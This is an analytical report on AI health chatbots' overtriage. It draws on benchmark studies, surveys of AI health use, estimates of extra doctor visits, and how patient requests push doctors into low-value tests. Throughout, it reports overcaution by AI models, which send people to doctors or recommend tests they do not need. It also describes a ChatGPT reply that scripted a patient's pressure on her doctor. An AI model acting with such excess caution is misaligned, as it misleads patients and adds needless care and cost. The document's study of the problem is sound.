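In *CARE-Bench*, 11 models answered in their own words. Each patient's story comes in stages, and at some stages the right response is to ask a question before giving any advice. Given only the patient's message, Gemini Pro recommended a professional in 6.5% of the cases where it shouldn't have, the lowest rate, compared with 43.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 64.2% for Gemini Flash Lite, the highest. But Gemini Pro also failed to recommend care in 78.8% of the cases that needed it.

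Not all of these errors were false alarms. At 74 of the 123 stages where recommending a professional counted as a mistake, the correct response was to ask a question first, and some of those patients would have turned out to need a doctor. At the other 49, the correct advice was to stay at home, and the models gave it 54.7% of the time on average, so their false alarm rate there was at most about 45%.

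Verily's assistant asks questions, and Patwardhan and colleagues tested it on simulated patients who gave information only when asked. It still sent 23 of the 59 home-care cases (39.0%) to a doctor, though none to immediate care. The overall overtriage rate was lower, at 11.0%, because it also covers 305 people who needed a routine appointment, for whom only advice to seek immediate care counted as overtriage. The assistant wrongly told 56 of those 305 to stay at home, so for this product missed appointments were as much of a problem as needless ones.

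*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians. Most of the models recommended unneeded visits, tests or referrals more often than the physicians did. The researchers then had a language model rewrite patients' messages to sound more emotional, to sound more hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. One emotional rewrite only added the word "really" to a question about arms that hurt after a sneeze.

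These rewrites often increased the excess care, and they made the models less accurate overall. In cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same, the physicians' average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. All five models were old by the time the results appeared (GPT-4o came out in 2024), so the study is better evidence that tone can matter than of how much it matters now.

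A comparison with England's existing service is too small to support firm conclusions. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and NHS 111 online, a symptom checker that follows fixed rules, on ten vignettes. Both chatbots sent one of the five non-emergencies, a kidney infection, to the emergency department. NHS 111 sent none there, but it rated one of the five emergencies as less urgent than it was. One error in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The scoring also distinguished only between the emergency department and everything else, so a chatbot could have sent the patient with a cold to a GP and still been marked correct.

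Yamin and colleagues tested newer models on the same boundary, using the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. By default, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 recognised 94 to 100% of the clear emergencies and sent 12 to 28% of the other patients to emergency care. ChatGPT Health had recognised 48% of the clear emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to emergency care. Many of the patients sent there without a clear emergency did need a doctor, so the 10% and 12 to 28% figures are not false-alarm rates.

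Most evidence from real patients concerns older technology. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for studies of AI triage in real primary care and found four, all of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. Overtriage ranged from 8%, for the Dutch app, to 29%, for a Finnish symptom checker that 877 walk-in patients used before a nurse assessed them. The commercial symptom checker Ada overtriaged 57.1% of the same Finnish patients. The review shows that excess caution predates chatbots, but its range doesn't apply to them.

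### Tests of whether models recommend unneeded care

A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that tested models on particular tests and treatments had a more reassuring result. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, gave six models hundreds of scenarios based on Choosing Wisely, a campaign against low-value care that the American Board of Internal Medicine founded in 2012. According to Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, the models advised against the unnecessary test or treatment in 94.6% of cases, and wrongly advised against a necessary one in only 0.6%.

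The models did worse than average with two medical tests. They recommended a needless electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and a needless thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases in which a small lump was found by chance. The second situation is close to the one that led to Owen losing his thyroid in the other version of his story. Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University added that chatbots could disagree sharply about identical cases, with the rate of needless recommendations ranging from under 10% to 80%.

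In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Cheng (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. This ratio doesn't show how much of the extra care was unneeded, because some of it may have been care the physicians should have ordered.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 AI models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate, and the study used these ratings to score the models. Failing to recommend something the patient needed accounted for 76.6% of the severely harmful errors. A hypothetical adviser that only offered reassurance did worse than most of the models, making a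 severe error in more than a quarter of the cases.

About half of all harmful errors were inappropriate recommendations, and the other 50.2% were omissions. A needless blood test seldom does severe harm by itself, so a count of severe errors will leave out most such tests. Wu and colleagues also measured "restraint", which sets aside a model's inappropriate recommendations and takes the share of the rest that were clearly appropriate. It ranged from 45% to 69%, so roughly a third to a half of the remaining recommendations were of doubtful value. Ten physicians tested on a subset of the cases did no better or worse on this measure. Models with more restraint tended to leave out more of the necessary care.

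### Why the results differ

The main figures measure different things:

| Source | Cases counted | What counted as excess | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Should stay home, symptoms only | Advice to see a doctor | 95.3% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Should stay home, findings included | Advice to see a doctor | 34.4% |
| *CARE-Bench* | Should stay home | Advice other than staying home | about 45% |
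| Patwardhan and colleagues | Should stay home | Advice to see a doctor | 39.0% |
| Yamin and colleagues | Not clear emergencies | Advice to seek emergency care | 12–28% |
| Alamoudi and colleagues | Mostly all patients, rule-based tools | Advice more urgent than a clinician's | 8–29% |
| Swan | A test or treatment was unnecessary | Recommending it | 5.4% |

The largest gap is between the last row and the first four, and the type of question probably explains most of it. "Does this patient need a thyroid scan?" is about a specific test, and medical societies have published advice on tests like that for years, which is very likely in the models' training data. When the question is "I have a sore throat, what should I do?", no test is specified, and the answer depends on the model's own threshold for acceptable risk. There are also fewer published lists of complaints that don't need a doctor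 than of unnecessary tests.

A question that assumes something should be done can have the opposite effect. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health cases. When the user asked for a recommendation within one type of treatment, the models more often suggested starting with options that they themselves rated below zero for suitability, though usually with conditions. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot which scan to get may fare worse than someone who asks whether to get one.

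The information in a case also affects how often overtriage occurs, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Adding objective findings removed most of ChatGPT Health's overtriage of mild cases. In the replication, the overtriage rate across all 60 vignettes was about 11% with findings and 13% without. The replication covered different models and every level of urgency, so the smaller difference doesn't contradict the original result, but it suggests that a few mild cases produced an unusually large effect.

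Models also differ widely, and no simple rule predicts how. In CARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 recommended unnecessary care less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and Claude Opus 4.7 less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With a short instruction added, Haiku did better than Opus. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that newer models agreed markedly better with official US recommendations on preventive care. But even recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which already have successors, overtriage a good deal.

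### Why models might be too cautious

Yamin and colleagues blame the arbitrary cost ratios that models apply when developers don't specify one. When the researchers stated a ratio in the prompt, the more capable models generally shifted toward it.

CARE-Bench provides a cruder test of the same idea. It ran every model a second time with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Averaged across the 11 models, the rate of missed care fell from 31% to 14% and the rate of unnecessary care rose from 41% to 49%, as expected with a lower threshold. The relative weight given to missed care and false alarms can't be the whole explanation, though. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies at the same rate of needless emergency referrals than expected from the probability estimates of GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it.

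Models may also raise false alarms because they don't ask enough questions. If a dizzy person hasn't said whether they skipped lunch or have weakness down one side, there is some reason to recommend a doctor. In CARE-Bench, the models asked a question in only 19.0% of the cases where they should have, and their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit instead. Asking helps but probably isn't enough, since Verily's assistant held a whole conversation and still sent 39% of the home-care cases to a doctor.

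Training may also reward caution. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that developers optimise models for general helpfulness and harmlessness without weighing the clinical harms of doing too much. This is plausible, and it fits Johnson and Gaissmaier's finding that models departed from official recommendations mainly by avoiding definite statements. Hedging can easily lead to a visit, since "you may want to have that checked" is the safest-sounding way to end almost any answer. But neither study tests this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after the relevant stage of training.

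Dean Ariel, a Clalit researcher, offered a different explanation to Swan: models learnt medicine from doctors' writing and picked up doctors' bad habits with it. The needless thyroid ultrasounds and electrocardiograms are consistent with his explanation, because doctors themselves disagree in these areas. So is the drop in the Verily assistant's overtriage, from 11% overall to 1% where all the physicians agreed. But the same pattern could also arise because, where physicians split three to two, the "correct" answer depends partly on which physicians reviewed the case, so any adviser will look wrong more often.

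Evidence on whether longer reasoning makes models more cautious is limited and mixed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw slightly more overtriage when two Claude models used extended thinking, but ran that comparison only once. Wu and colleagues found that reasoning models showed more restraint.

Users may also cause false alarms by insisting on a scan. The study by Clalit and Ben-Gurion did not test this, and its researchers said that it needed further work. Ariel told the Israeli news site ynet (2026) that models had become much better at keeping to their advice when they recognised a potential danger, but that people could eventually get them to change it. Ramaswamy and colleagues provide indirect evidence. In the borderline cases they tested, adding a remark from friends or family that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. If a relative's reassurance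 can change the advice, a frightened patient's persistence probably can too. The single-message tests above would miss this, so they may understate false alarms among the people who ask most often.

### A range for the formula

The share of answers that are false alarms is the product of two numbers:

> share answered with a false alarm = share of people asking who need no professional × share of those people whom the AI sends to one anyway

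In Verily's test, the assistant sent 39% of the cases that belonged at home to a doctor, but false alarms made up only 3% of its answers because there were so few of those cases. If half of the cases had belonged at home, an assistant that made this mistake at the same rate would have raised false alarms in almost 20% of its answers.

A reasonable range for the share sent to a professional anyway is 25% to 65%, with 40% as a central guess. The low end is roughly the Dutch app's rate with real users, and also allows for conditional advice that never leads to a visit. The high end is ChatGPT Health's overall rate. The central guess is close to both Verily's 39% and the 45% ceiling from CARE-Bench. The 95% rate for symptoms alone suggests the true share could be higher, but it comes from four vignettes, one product and a compulsory letter, which is too little evidence to base a range on.

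The share of people who need no professional is harder to estimate, because the test designers chose their own mix of cases. The nurse judged that 30% of the Dutch app's 126 users needed no professional. Those users were seeking help outside clinic hours, and a free chatbot probably attracts milder complaints. The range of 30% to 70%, with a midpoint of 50%, is therefore an assumption.

Multiplying the low ends gives about 8%, the central guesses 20% and the high ends 46%. We can roughly check these figures against Alamoudi and colleagues, who recalculated three of their four studies by whether the tool advised contacting a professional or staying at home, and got a pooled rate of 9.6% (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 18.6%). Those tools were rule-based and the studies differed a lot, but the pooled rate is roughly in line with the low estimate for chatbots.

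The range applies only when someone describes a symptom and asks what to do. CARE-Bench cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved a personal symptom or condition. Applying 20% to every health question would therefore overstate the number of false alarms several times over. When someone asks whether to have a particular test, about 5% is a better starting point, rising to between 28% and 43% for tests that doctors disagree about.

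## How many people ask AI about their health, and what they do next

About a quarter of American adults ask AI about physical symptoms, and most people who use it for physical health say they saw a professional afterwards. It is much harder to establish how many of those visits would not have happened without AI, and most of the commonly quoted figures don't measure this.

### Counting the people who ask

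Surveys put the share of American adults who ask AI about health at between 25% and 60%. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports the low figure, from a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults, and the high figure comes from a survey by OpenAI. Three other polls gave figures in between. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults, and a later KFF (2026) poll asked 2,480 adults how often they asked AI about health. The third, Verasight's *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions*, polled 510.

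| Survey | What people said they had done | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| West Health, October to December 2025 | Used AI for healthcare information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Used AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | Used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year | 32% |
| Verasight, June 2025 | Used a language model for health information in the past year | 49% |
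| OpenAI, published January 2026 | Used AI for health or healthcare in the past three months | about 60% |

KFF's figure of 32% is probably too low for a full year, because people who asked AI once, months ago, may well forget it when a pollster calls. KFF also found that 29% use AI every month. Together, the two figures would mean that almost nobody uses it only occasionally, but in Verasight's poll, 20% of adults had used it just once or twice in the year.

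The count is also uncertain because many search engines now put an AI summary above the links, and someone who reads one may or may not tell a pollster that they "used AI". In the KFF poll from early 2026, 68% of adults had looked for health information with a search engine. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese's account of the West Health survey for Gallup, reports that 55% named AI tools built into web search among those they used for health.

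OpenAI's logs, which don't depend on users' memory, show that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, or about 200 million people. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) gives a slightly higher OpenAI figure, 230 million, for questions about health and wellness. Both figures are worldwide, and the healthcare questions include some about insurance claims and bills, so neither figure can be used in the cost formula without adjustment.

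### Symptoms, test results and everything else

A false alarm like Owen's starts with a question about a symptom. KFF found that 27% of adults had asked AI about symptoms or for general information about a condition in the past year, and 16% had asked for help deciding whether to see a doctor. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* reports that 23% had asked about physical symptoms in the past 30 days, slightly fewer than the 24% who had asked about nutrition or exercise.

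West Health's figures imply about 265 million US adults, so 23% is about 61 million people in a month and 27% is about 72 million in a year. The gap between the monthly and yearly figures should be larger, and KFF's figure includes people who had no symptoms. Still, 60 to 70 million American adults is a reasonable estimate to use in the formula.

Questions about test results are nearly as common. In the KFF poll, 19% of adults had asked AI to explain a test, lab result or diagnosis, and 28% of AI health users said a major reason for using it was that their results arrived before they could discuss them with a provider. Like Owen with his platelet count, these people already have a doctor, so a false alarm is more likely to lead to a worried message or a repeat test than a first appointment. An estimate based only on extra visits will miss many of these messages and tests.

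### Repeated questions and health anxiety

The formula also uses the number of questions per person, which can be roughly estimated from Verasight's answers. Over the year, 20% of adults had asked once or twice, 12% asked once or twice a month, and 17% asked at least weekly, including 3% who asked every day. If these four groups asked 1.5, 18, 52 and 365 questions a year, the average is about 42 per user.

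Only a minority of those questions concern symptoms. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults agreed to share, from July 2025 to June 2026. About 22% were about health, including emotional support, and a quarter of those concerned a symptom or condition. A quarter of the 42 health questions per user per year is about ten. The Rutgers data suggest a lower figure. If the panel shared everything, each person had about 52 conversations in the year, and about three concerned a symptom or condition. Three to ten a year is therefore a sensible range, although people who agree to share their conversations may not be typical.

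On the same assumptions, Verasight's daily users are 6% of the people who ask, but they ask more than half of the questions. Some of them probably have a long-term illness or are counting calories. Others may have health anxiety, a persistent fear of being seriously ill that reassurance relieves only for a while. Psychologists sometimes call the online version cyberchondria, in which a person looks up a symptom, feels better or worse, and looks again.

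A chatbot suits people who ask the same health question repeatedly unusually well, because it will answer every time. People did this before chatbots, too. In a Dutch study of a triage app from 2014 and 2015, one user complained that the advice varied when they filled in the app several times. Rutgers found that health's share of conversations peaks at about one in eight, at around 5 and 6 am. This could be because worried people are lying awake or because older people get up early.

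It is unclear whether anxious users cost more. A calm answer at 5 am might prevent an appointment, and someone who checks every day might have seen a doctor often anyway. None of these surveys measured anxiety. To find out, researchers would have to measure it before people start using a chatbot, then track their doctor visits for months. Until then, the safest assumption, as in the earlier example of uneven users, is that the people who ask most also act most readily on an alarm, which makes the total higher than the averages suggest.

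### What people say they did next

KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who used it for mental health. The 42% of physical health users who did not follow up can't all be counted as visits saved, because many had asked about something that never needed a visit and others couldn't get one. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without following up, so well over half of the young users did not follow up. In that age group, 38% of AI health users gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason for asking AI, and 29% gave the cost.

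The other 58% were not extra visits either. In the same poll, 80% of all adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year. Raynes and Maese report that 59% of recent users turned to AI for research before seeing a doctor and 56% did so afterwards, when they had already made the visit.

West Health and Gallup asked recent users of AI for health information whether, in the past 30 days, they had skipped a provider visit they would otherwise have made because of what AI told them (*Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Fourteen percent said yes, which West Health projects to about 14 million adults.

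That number doesn't follow from the survey's headline figure of 66 million users, since 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. To get 14 million, the base has to be about 100 million people. The other results point to a base of that size:

- The question went to 2,407 of the 5,660 people in the survey, or 43% before weighting.
- Of all respondents, 23% had asked about symptoms, compared with 58% of recent users. Dividing one by the other makes recent users 40% of adults.
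- The same division for side effects, diagnoses and medical information gives between 39% and 41%.

Forty per cent of adults is about 106 million people, and 14% of that is about 15 million, close enough to 14 million for rounding to explain the difference. The 14% therefore applies to this larger group, not to the 66 million. Oddly, 40% of adults had used AI for health in the past month, but only 25% said they had used it for healthcare information. Some people probably don't think of a question about protein or side effects as "healthcare" but said yes when they saw it on a list.

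West Health also says that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider", but this looks like a misreading. The question allowed only yes or no, and 14% and 84% add up to nearly everyone, so the 84% probably answered no. Someone who never intended to see a doctor would also have answered no.

Even with the right base, the 14 million figure counts people who believe they skipped a visit, and some of them needed that visit. The survey's other encouraging results also rely on patients' own judgment. West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* reports that 19% thought AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure and 22% thought it had helped them catch a health issue earlier. Both questions asked whether this had "ever" happened, so the results can't be added to a monthly figure. Patients also have little way to tell whether either belief is right.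 Someone who skips a test never learns what it would have found, and the Owen who had his thyroid removed because of a harmless cancer would say that AI caught it early.

### Whether people follow the advice

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using a chatbot did worse than the chatbot did alone. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and the right level of care in 56%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. Some participants left out important details, and some didn't take up a correct suggestion. For the same reasons, some false alarms presumably don't reach or convince users, so the false alarm rate in a vignette test is not the rate at which people come away alarmed. But the participants were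 imagining an illness, and a person with real chest pain may pay closer attention.

Evidence from people with real symptoms comes mostly from older tools. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that overtriage may lead to unnecessary care, citing a finding that 60% of overtriaged users of one tool intended to follow its advice. The finding comes from a 2018 study of the Dutch app by Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application*. The nurse in that study found only ten cases of overtriage, so the 60% is apparently six people. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

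A more reliable figure from the same study is that 65% of the 4,456 people who used the app for a current problem intended to follow its advice. The share was highest among those told to contact their own doctor in working hours (75%), and lower among those told to contact the out-of-hours clinic (61%) or to wait and see (56%). So people were not especially reluctant to accept reassurance or especially keen to go to the clinic. The 39 people who told the nurse they would not follow the advice gave 33 reasons. About a quarter of the reasons were that they had already contacted a doctor, and in those cases an alarm could not have prompted a first visit.

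People also do less than they intend. Alamoudi and colleagues describe an American study of a COVID-19 self-triage tool. Of the patients the tool classed as emergencies, 53% did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Many people were avoiding hospitals then, so the figure may be lower for a chatbot today.

The share of people who say they trust AI for health information depends on how the poll asks. In KFF's poll, 69% of those who used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. Gallup offered a neutral option, which a third of recent users chose, and only 33% said they trusted AI's health information. Only 4% trusted it strongly, but 14% had skipped a medical visit because of it, so most of those who skipped a visit did not strongly trust the information. This suggests that people will act on AI advice even when they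 have doubts about it.

Some evidence suggests that wording matters. Verzantvoort and colleagues found that users who considered the app clear had almost eight times the odds of being satisfied with it, and satisfied users had 2.5 times the odds of intending to follow its advice. But these are only correlations, and clear wording is not the same as confident wording. A proper test of confident wording would give people the same advice in either firm or hesitant language and compare how many in each group go to the doctor.

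Many users think they can spot a bad answer. Among people who use AI for health at least monthly, KFF found that 69% were confident they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of everyone else. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested rated their own confidence as high in nearly every answer, right or wrong, so a confident tone does little to help users tell which answers are right. Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all users in a Pew survey found the information helpful, but someone sent to a doctor "just in case" who then hears that nothing is wrong has no particular reason to call the advice unhelpful.

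### Are chatbots filling emergency departments?

AI chatbots could be increasing visits to emergency departments. The newer models that Yamin and colleagues tested recommended emergency care for 12 to 28% of patients without a clear emergency. But test results don't show that more people actually go, and the evidence for an increase in visits is poor.

The Adelaide doctor's experience suggests that patients rarely mention the chatbot, so clinicians' impressions can't settle the question. Needless urgent visits were also common long before chatbots, so an emergency doctor who sees many minor complaints today can't conclude that chatbots are the cause. Verzantvoort and colleagues cite British figures in which staff or researchers considered 41 to 60% of out-of-hours contacts unnecessary.

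Records of actual visits would be better evidence, but Alamoudi and colleagues found no study of generative AI in real primary care that met their criteria. They do cite figures showing that online requests to general practices in England roughly tripled, from 2.7 million a month in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025. Chatbots spread over the same period, but people who used to phone probably account for much of the rise, since the figures count only requests made through online forms.

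Some evidence suggests that symptom apps can also direct people to less urgent care than they would choose themselves. *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients* tested an app on people who had already come to emergency care. Among 378 patients in the three least urgent categories, the app would have sent 39% to a general practitioner and told another 4% that they didn't need a doctor. These patients might not have followed the advice, just as many callers to the American nurse line went to an emergency department even after being reassured.

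The claim that chatbots are sending more people to emergency departments is plausible but unproven, and they could even be reducing visits overall.

### What would measure extra visits

A pollster could ask people whether AI had led them to see a doctor they would not otherwise have seen. Gallup's published list of outcomes has no such item, although it includes avoided tests and problems caught early. Adding one would help only a little. Owen, who went to the doctor after asking a chatbot, would have to guess whether he would have gone without it. He also couldn't say that the alarm was false, because the doctor ordered two tests, which to him looks like proof that the chatbot's concern was justified.

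A randomised trial could measure how health chatbots change people's use of care without guesswork. An insurer could invite a random half of its members to use a chatbot, then use its claims records to compare the two groups' visits, tests and treatment. The comparison would capture both added and skipped visits without relying on people's memory.

Many members who weren't invited to use a chatbot would use one anyway, but a standard correction accounts for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the invitation raises the share using a chatbot from 30% to 60%, and the share who see a doctor in a given month from 10% to 10.3%. Dividing the 0.3-point rise in visits by the 30-point rise in use gives an increase of one percentage point among people who used a chatbot because of the invitation. This works only if the invitation affects visits solely through chatbot use. A good chance of detecting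 a difference that small would require about 160,000 people in each half, which is feasible for a large insurer.

The trial would measure the net effect of having a chatbot, including both false alarms and correct ones. To isolate false alarms, a developer could vary the chatbot's advice for minor complaints where physicians consider it acceptable either to see a doctor or to wait. The chatbot would tell a random half of users to see a doctor within 48 hours and the rest to stay at home unless they got worse. With the users' consent, researchers could then check medical records. The difference in visits between the two groups would be almost exactly the quantity required for the formula.

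Without such a trial, we have to assume what share of false alarms lead to an extra visit. It could be close to zero, since chatbot users in the trial by Bean and colleagues did not choose significantly more urgent care than people using their usual sources. For a maximum, we can assume that about half of the 60% who intended to follow the Dutch app would go, as with the COVID-19 tool. That gives 28%, but some of those people would have gone anyway, so 25% is a generous upper limit. A reasonable central guess is 10%.

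If each of the 61 million Americans who ask about symptoms in a month asked one question, a fifth of the answers were false alarms, and 10% of those led to a visit, the result would be about 1.2 million extra visits. In Gallup's survey, the equivalent of 14 million people said they had skipped a visit in a month. Some of them are surely wrong about what they would have done, and people who ask several questions would add to the extra visits. But the number of reported skipped visits is more than ten times the estimate of extra visits, so counting only the extra visits could make a net decrease in visits look like an increase.

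## Why professionals order tests on an alarm they doubt

Owen's doctor thought he had a cold and ordered two tests anyway. Doctors often do this, and they mostly know it. In *Overtreatment in the United States* (2017), a survey of 2,106 American physicians, the median estimate was that about a quarter of tests were unnecessary. Doctors order them partly because they bear few of the consequences of a needless test but have to deal with the patient who doesn't get one.

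### What a test costs the doctor

The rule for when an alarm is worth raising also works for tests, but the costs that a doctor feels are different from society's. A doctor who thought only about the personal consequences would order a test when

> p × M + R + F > T

Here p is the chance of disease, M is the blame and regret the doctor would face for a missed diagnosis, R is the time and friction of refusing the test, F is any income from it, and T is the trouble of ordering it.

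Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disease is 0.5% and a miss would cost $10,000, so the expected cost of not testing is $50. If the test costs $100, including its possible harms, it isn't worth doing for society. But the doctor doesn't pay the $100. If ordering the test takes $20 worth of the doctor's time and refusing takes $30 worth, the doctor will order it even when the chance of disease is zero.

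Real doctors also care about their patients' health and money, which raises T. But doubting an alarm lowers only the first term, because the time, the friction and the fee don't depend on how likely the disease is.

### Requests from patients

The best evidence that patients' requests change what doctors do comes from a trial that used actors as patients. In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) sent the actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in three American cities. Some actors described major depression, while others described adjustment disorder, a shorter-lived reaction to a stressful event, for which the case for medication is much weaker. On each visit, the actor was randomly assigned to ask for a particular brand of antidepressant, ask about medication in general, or make no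 request.

| Share of visits in which the doctor prescribed an antidepressant | No request | General request | Request for a brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Adjustment disorder | 10% | 39% | 55% |

The adjustment disorder visits are the closest to a false alarm. Doctors seldom saw a reason to prescribe without a request, and with one they prescribed about four to five times as often. It's less clear whether a specific request works better than a general one. Each percentage comes from only about 50 visits, so the gap between 39% and 55% could be chance, and for major depression the general request worked better. So Owen might have got his blood test without naming glandular fever.

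Doctors were also more likely to consider and record a diagnosis if the actor had asked for medication (88% against 65% for depression, and 50% against 18% for adjustment disorder), according to NIMH, the US government's mental health research institute. This makes low-value care harder to count from medical records, because the treatment will look justified if the request changes the diagnosis as well.

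Doctors say much the same about tests. PerryUndem's *Unnecessary Tests and Procedures In the Health Care System* (2014) reports a telephone survey of 600 American physicians. The foundation behind Choosing Wisely commissioned the survey, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded it. Almost half of the doctors said that patients asked them for an unnecessary test or procedure at least once a week. Asked about a "quite insistent" patient who was convinced they needed a particular test that the doctor knew was unnecessary, 53% said they would order it and 40% said they would refuse. KFF Health News' *Doctors Think Others Often Prescribe Unnecessary Care* reports that 48% would advise against the test but still order it, which leaves only about 5% who would order it without objecting.

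That 53% applies to the most difficult patients. In the same survey, 87% of doctors said they always or almost always explain why a requested test is unnecessary, and 70% said that patients always or often take the advice. If three in ten patients persisted and doctors agreed to half of their requests, only about 15% of all requests would succeed. But the doctors whom the actors visited agreed far more often. Doctors may not realise how easily a request sways them, or they may find it harder to refuse a sad patient a prescription than to refuse a scan.

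### Requests that start with a chatbot

A chatbot can suggest the request and then coach the patient in making it. *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026, reprinting reporting from The New York Times) describes Cheryl Reed, a writer who suspected that a heart-rhythm drug had caused her abnormal blood results. She asked ChatGPT how to convince her doctor to take her off the drug. The reply was a five-part plan with a script, which would, according to ChatGPT, leave the doctor "very little ground to argue". The doctor reluctantly agreed.

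*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of chatbots on a much larger scale. For a month in 2025, the researchers worked with a public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked online with one of 117 doctors, the hospital sent a random half of them a link to a chatbot they could consult before the appointment. The researchers then compared the medical records of 11,666 visits.

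Giving patients a link to the chatbot raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from about 22%, and lowered the share with a prescription by 4.6 points, from just under 90%. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link. If those patients account for the whole difference, using the chatbot raised testing by 16 points and lowered prescribing by 27.

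These effects are surprisingly large for conversations in which patients sent an average of about 1.2 messages. Given the sample size, the 2.7-point effect could be roughly 1 to 4 points, or 7 to 25 points among users. The hospital also sent patients the link and encouraged them to use it, so they may have taken the answers more seriously than Owen took his.

The logs show that the idea of a test came mostly from the chatbot, which brought up tests in 58.2% of its replies, while patients mentioned them in 8.5% of their messages. When the chatbot mentioned testing, it recommended it without caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Chen and colleagues sent the same opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six recommended tests without caution in 92 to 99% of mentions.

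Chen and colleagues attribute this to liability. A company could be sued if its chatbot recommends a drug that hurts someone, but patients and insurers pay for a needless test. That may be right, though a model trained only on textbooks would probably also warn more about drugs than about blood tests, because drugs have more side effects. Better evidence for the role of design is that some models recommended medication without caution in as few as 10% of mentions and others in as many as 56%.

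The extra testing came mainly from doctors who had said in a survey that they found patients' own medical knowledge helpful. Doctors who thought patients should strictly follow instructions showed little or no effect. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors were accommodating requests rather than protecting themselves from better-informed patients, though they acknowledge the experiment can't separate the two motives.

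All of these patients had already booked, and the link didn't change how many turned up, so the trial measures the added tests that a count of extra visits leaves out. It doesn't show how many of those tests were low-value. Total spending didn't change significantly, because spending on drugs fell. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so the chatbot may well have reduced low-value care overall in this hospital. Where doctors already prescribe less, there would be fewer savings to offset the tests.

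### Time and payment

Refusing a test takes longer than ordering one. In the PerryUndem survey, 61% of doctors who saw at least 100 patients a week said they would order the unneeded test for the insistent patient, compared with 48% of those who saw fewer. Busier doctors may differ from the others in other ways, and only 13% of all doctors surveyed called lack of time a major reason for their own unnecessary orders. But 78% thought more time with patients would help reduce such orders.

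AI may give doctors more to explain. Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston, told The New York Times that about a third of his patients consult a chatbot before they see him. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, which relays reporting from The Wall Street Journal, quotes Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida. Some of his patients have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol medication, and others respond to a recommendation by saying they will ask AI. Mary Mulcahey, a sports medicine specialist in Illinois, said chatbots often lack the context to distinguish injuries that need different treatment, such as different tears of the knee cartilage.

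These are complaints from a few doctors, without measurements of the time involved, and the Sichuan trial gives some reason to doubt that visits always get longer. Doctors there reported that patients who had used the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly and were easier to communicate with, but were less inclined to follow advice. The time saved by a clear history is lost if the patient then argues about the plan. With visits averaging nine minutes, even a short argument would matter.

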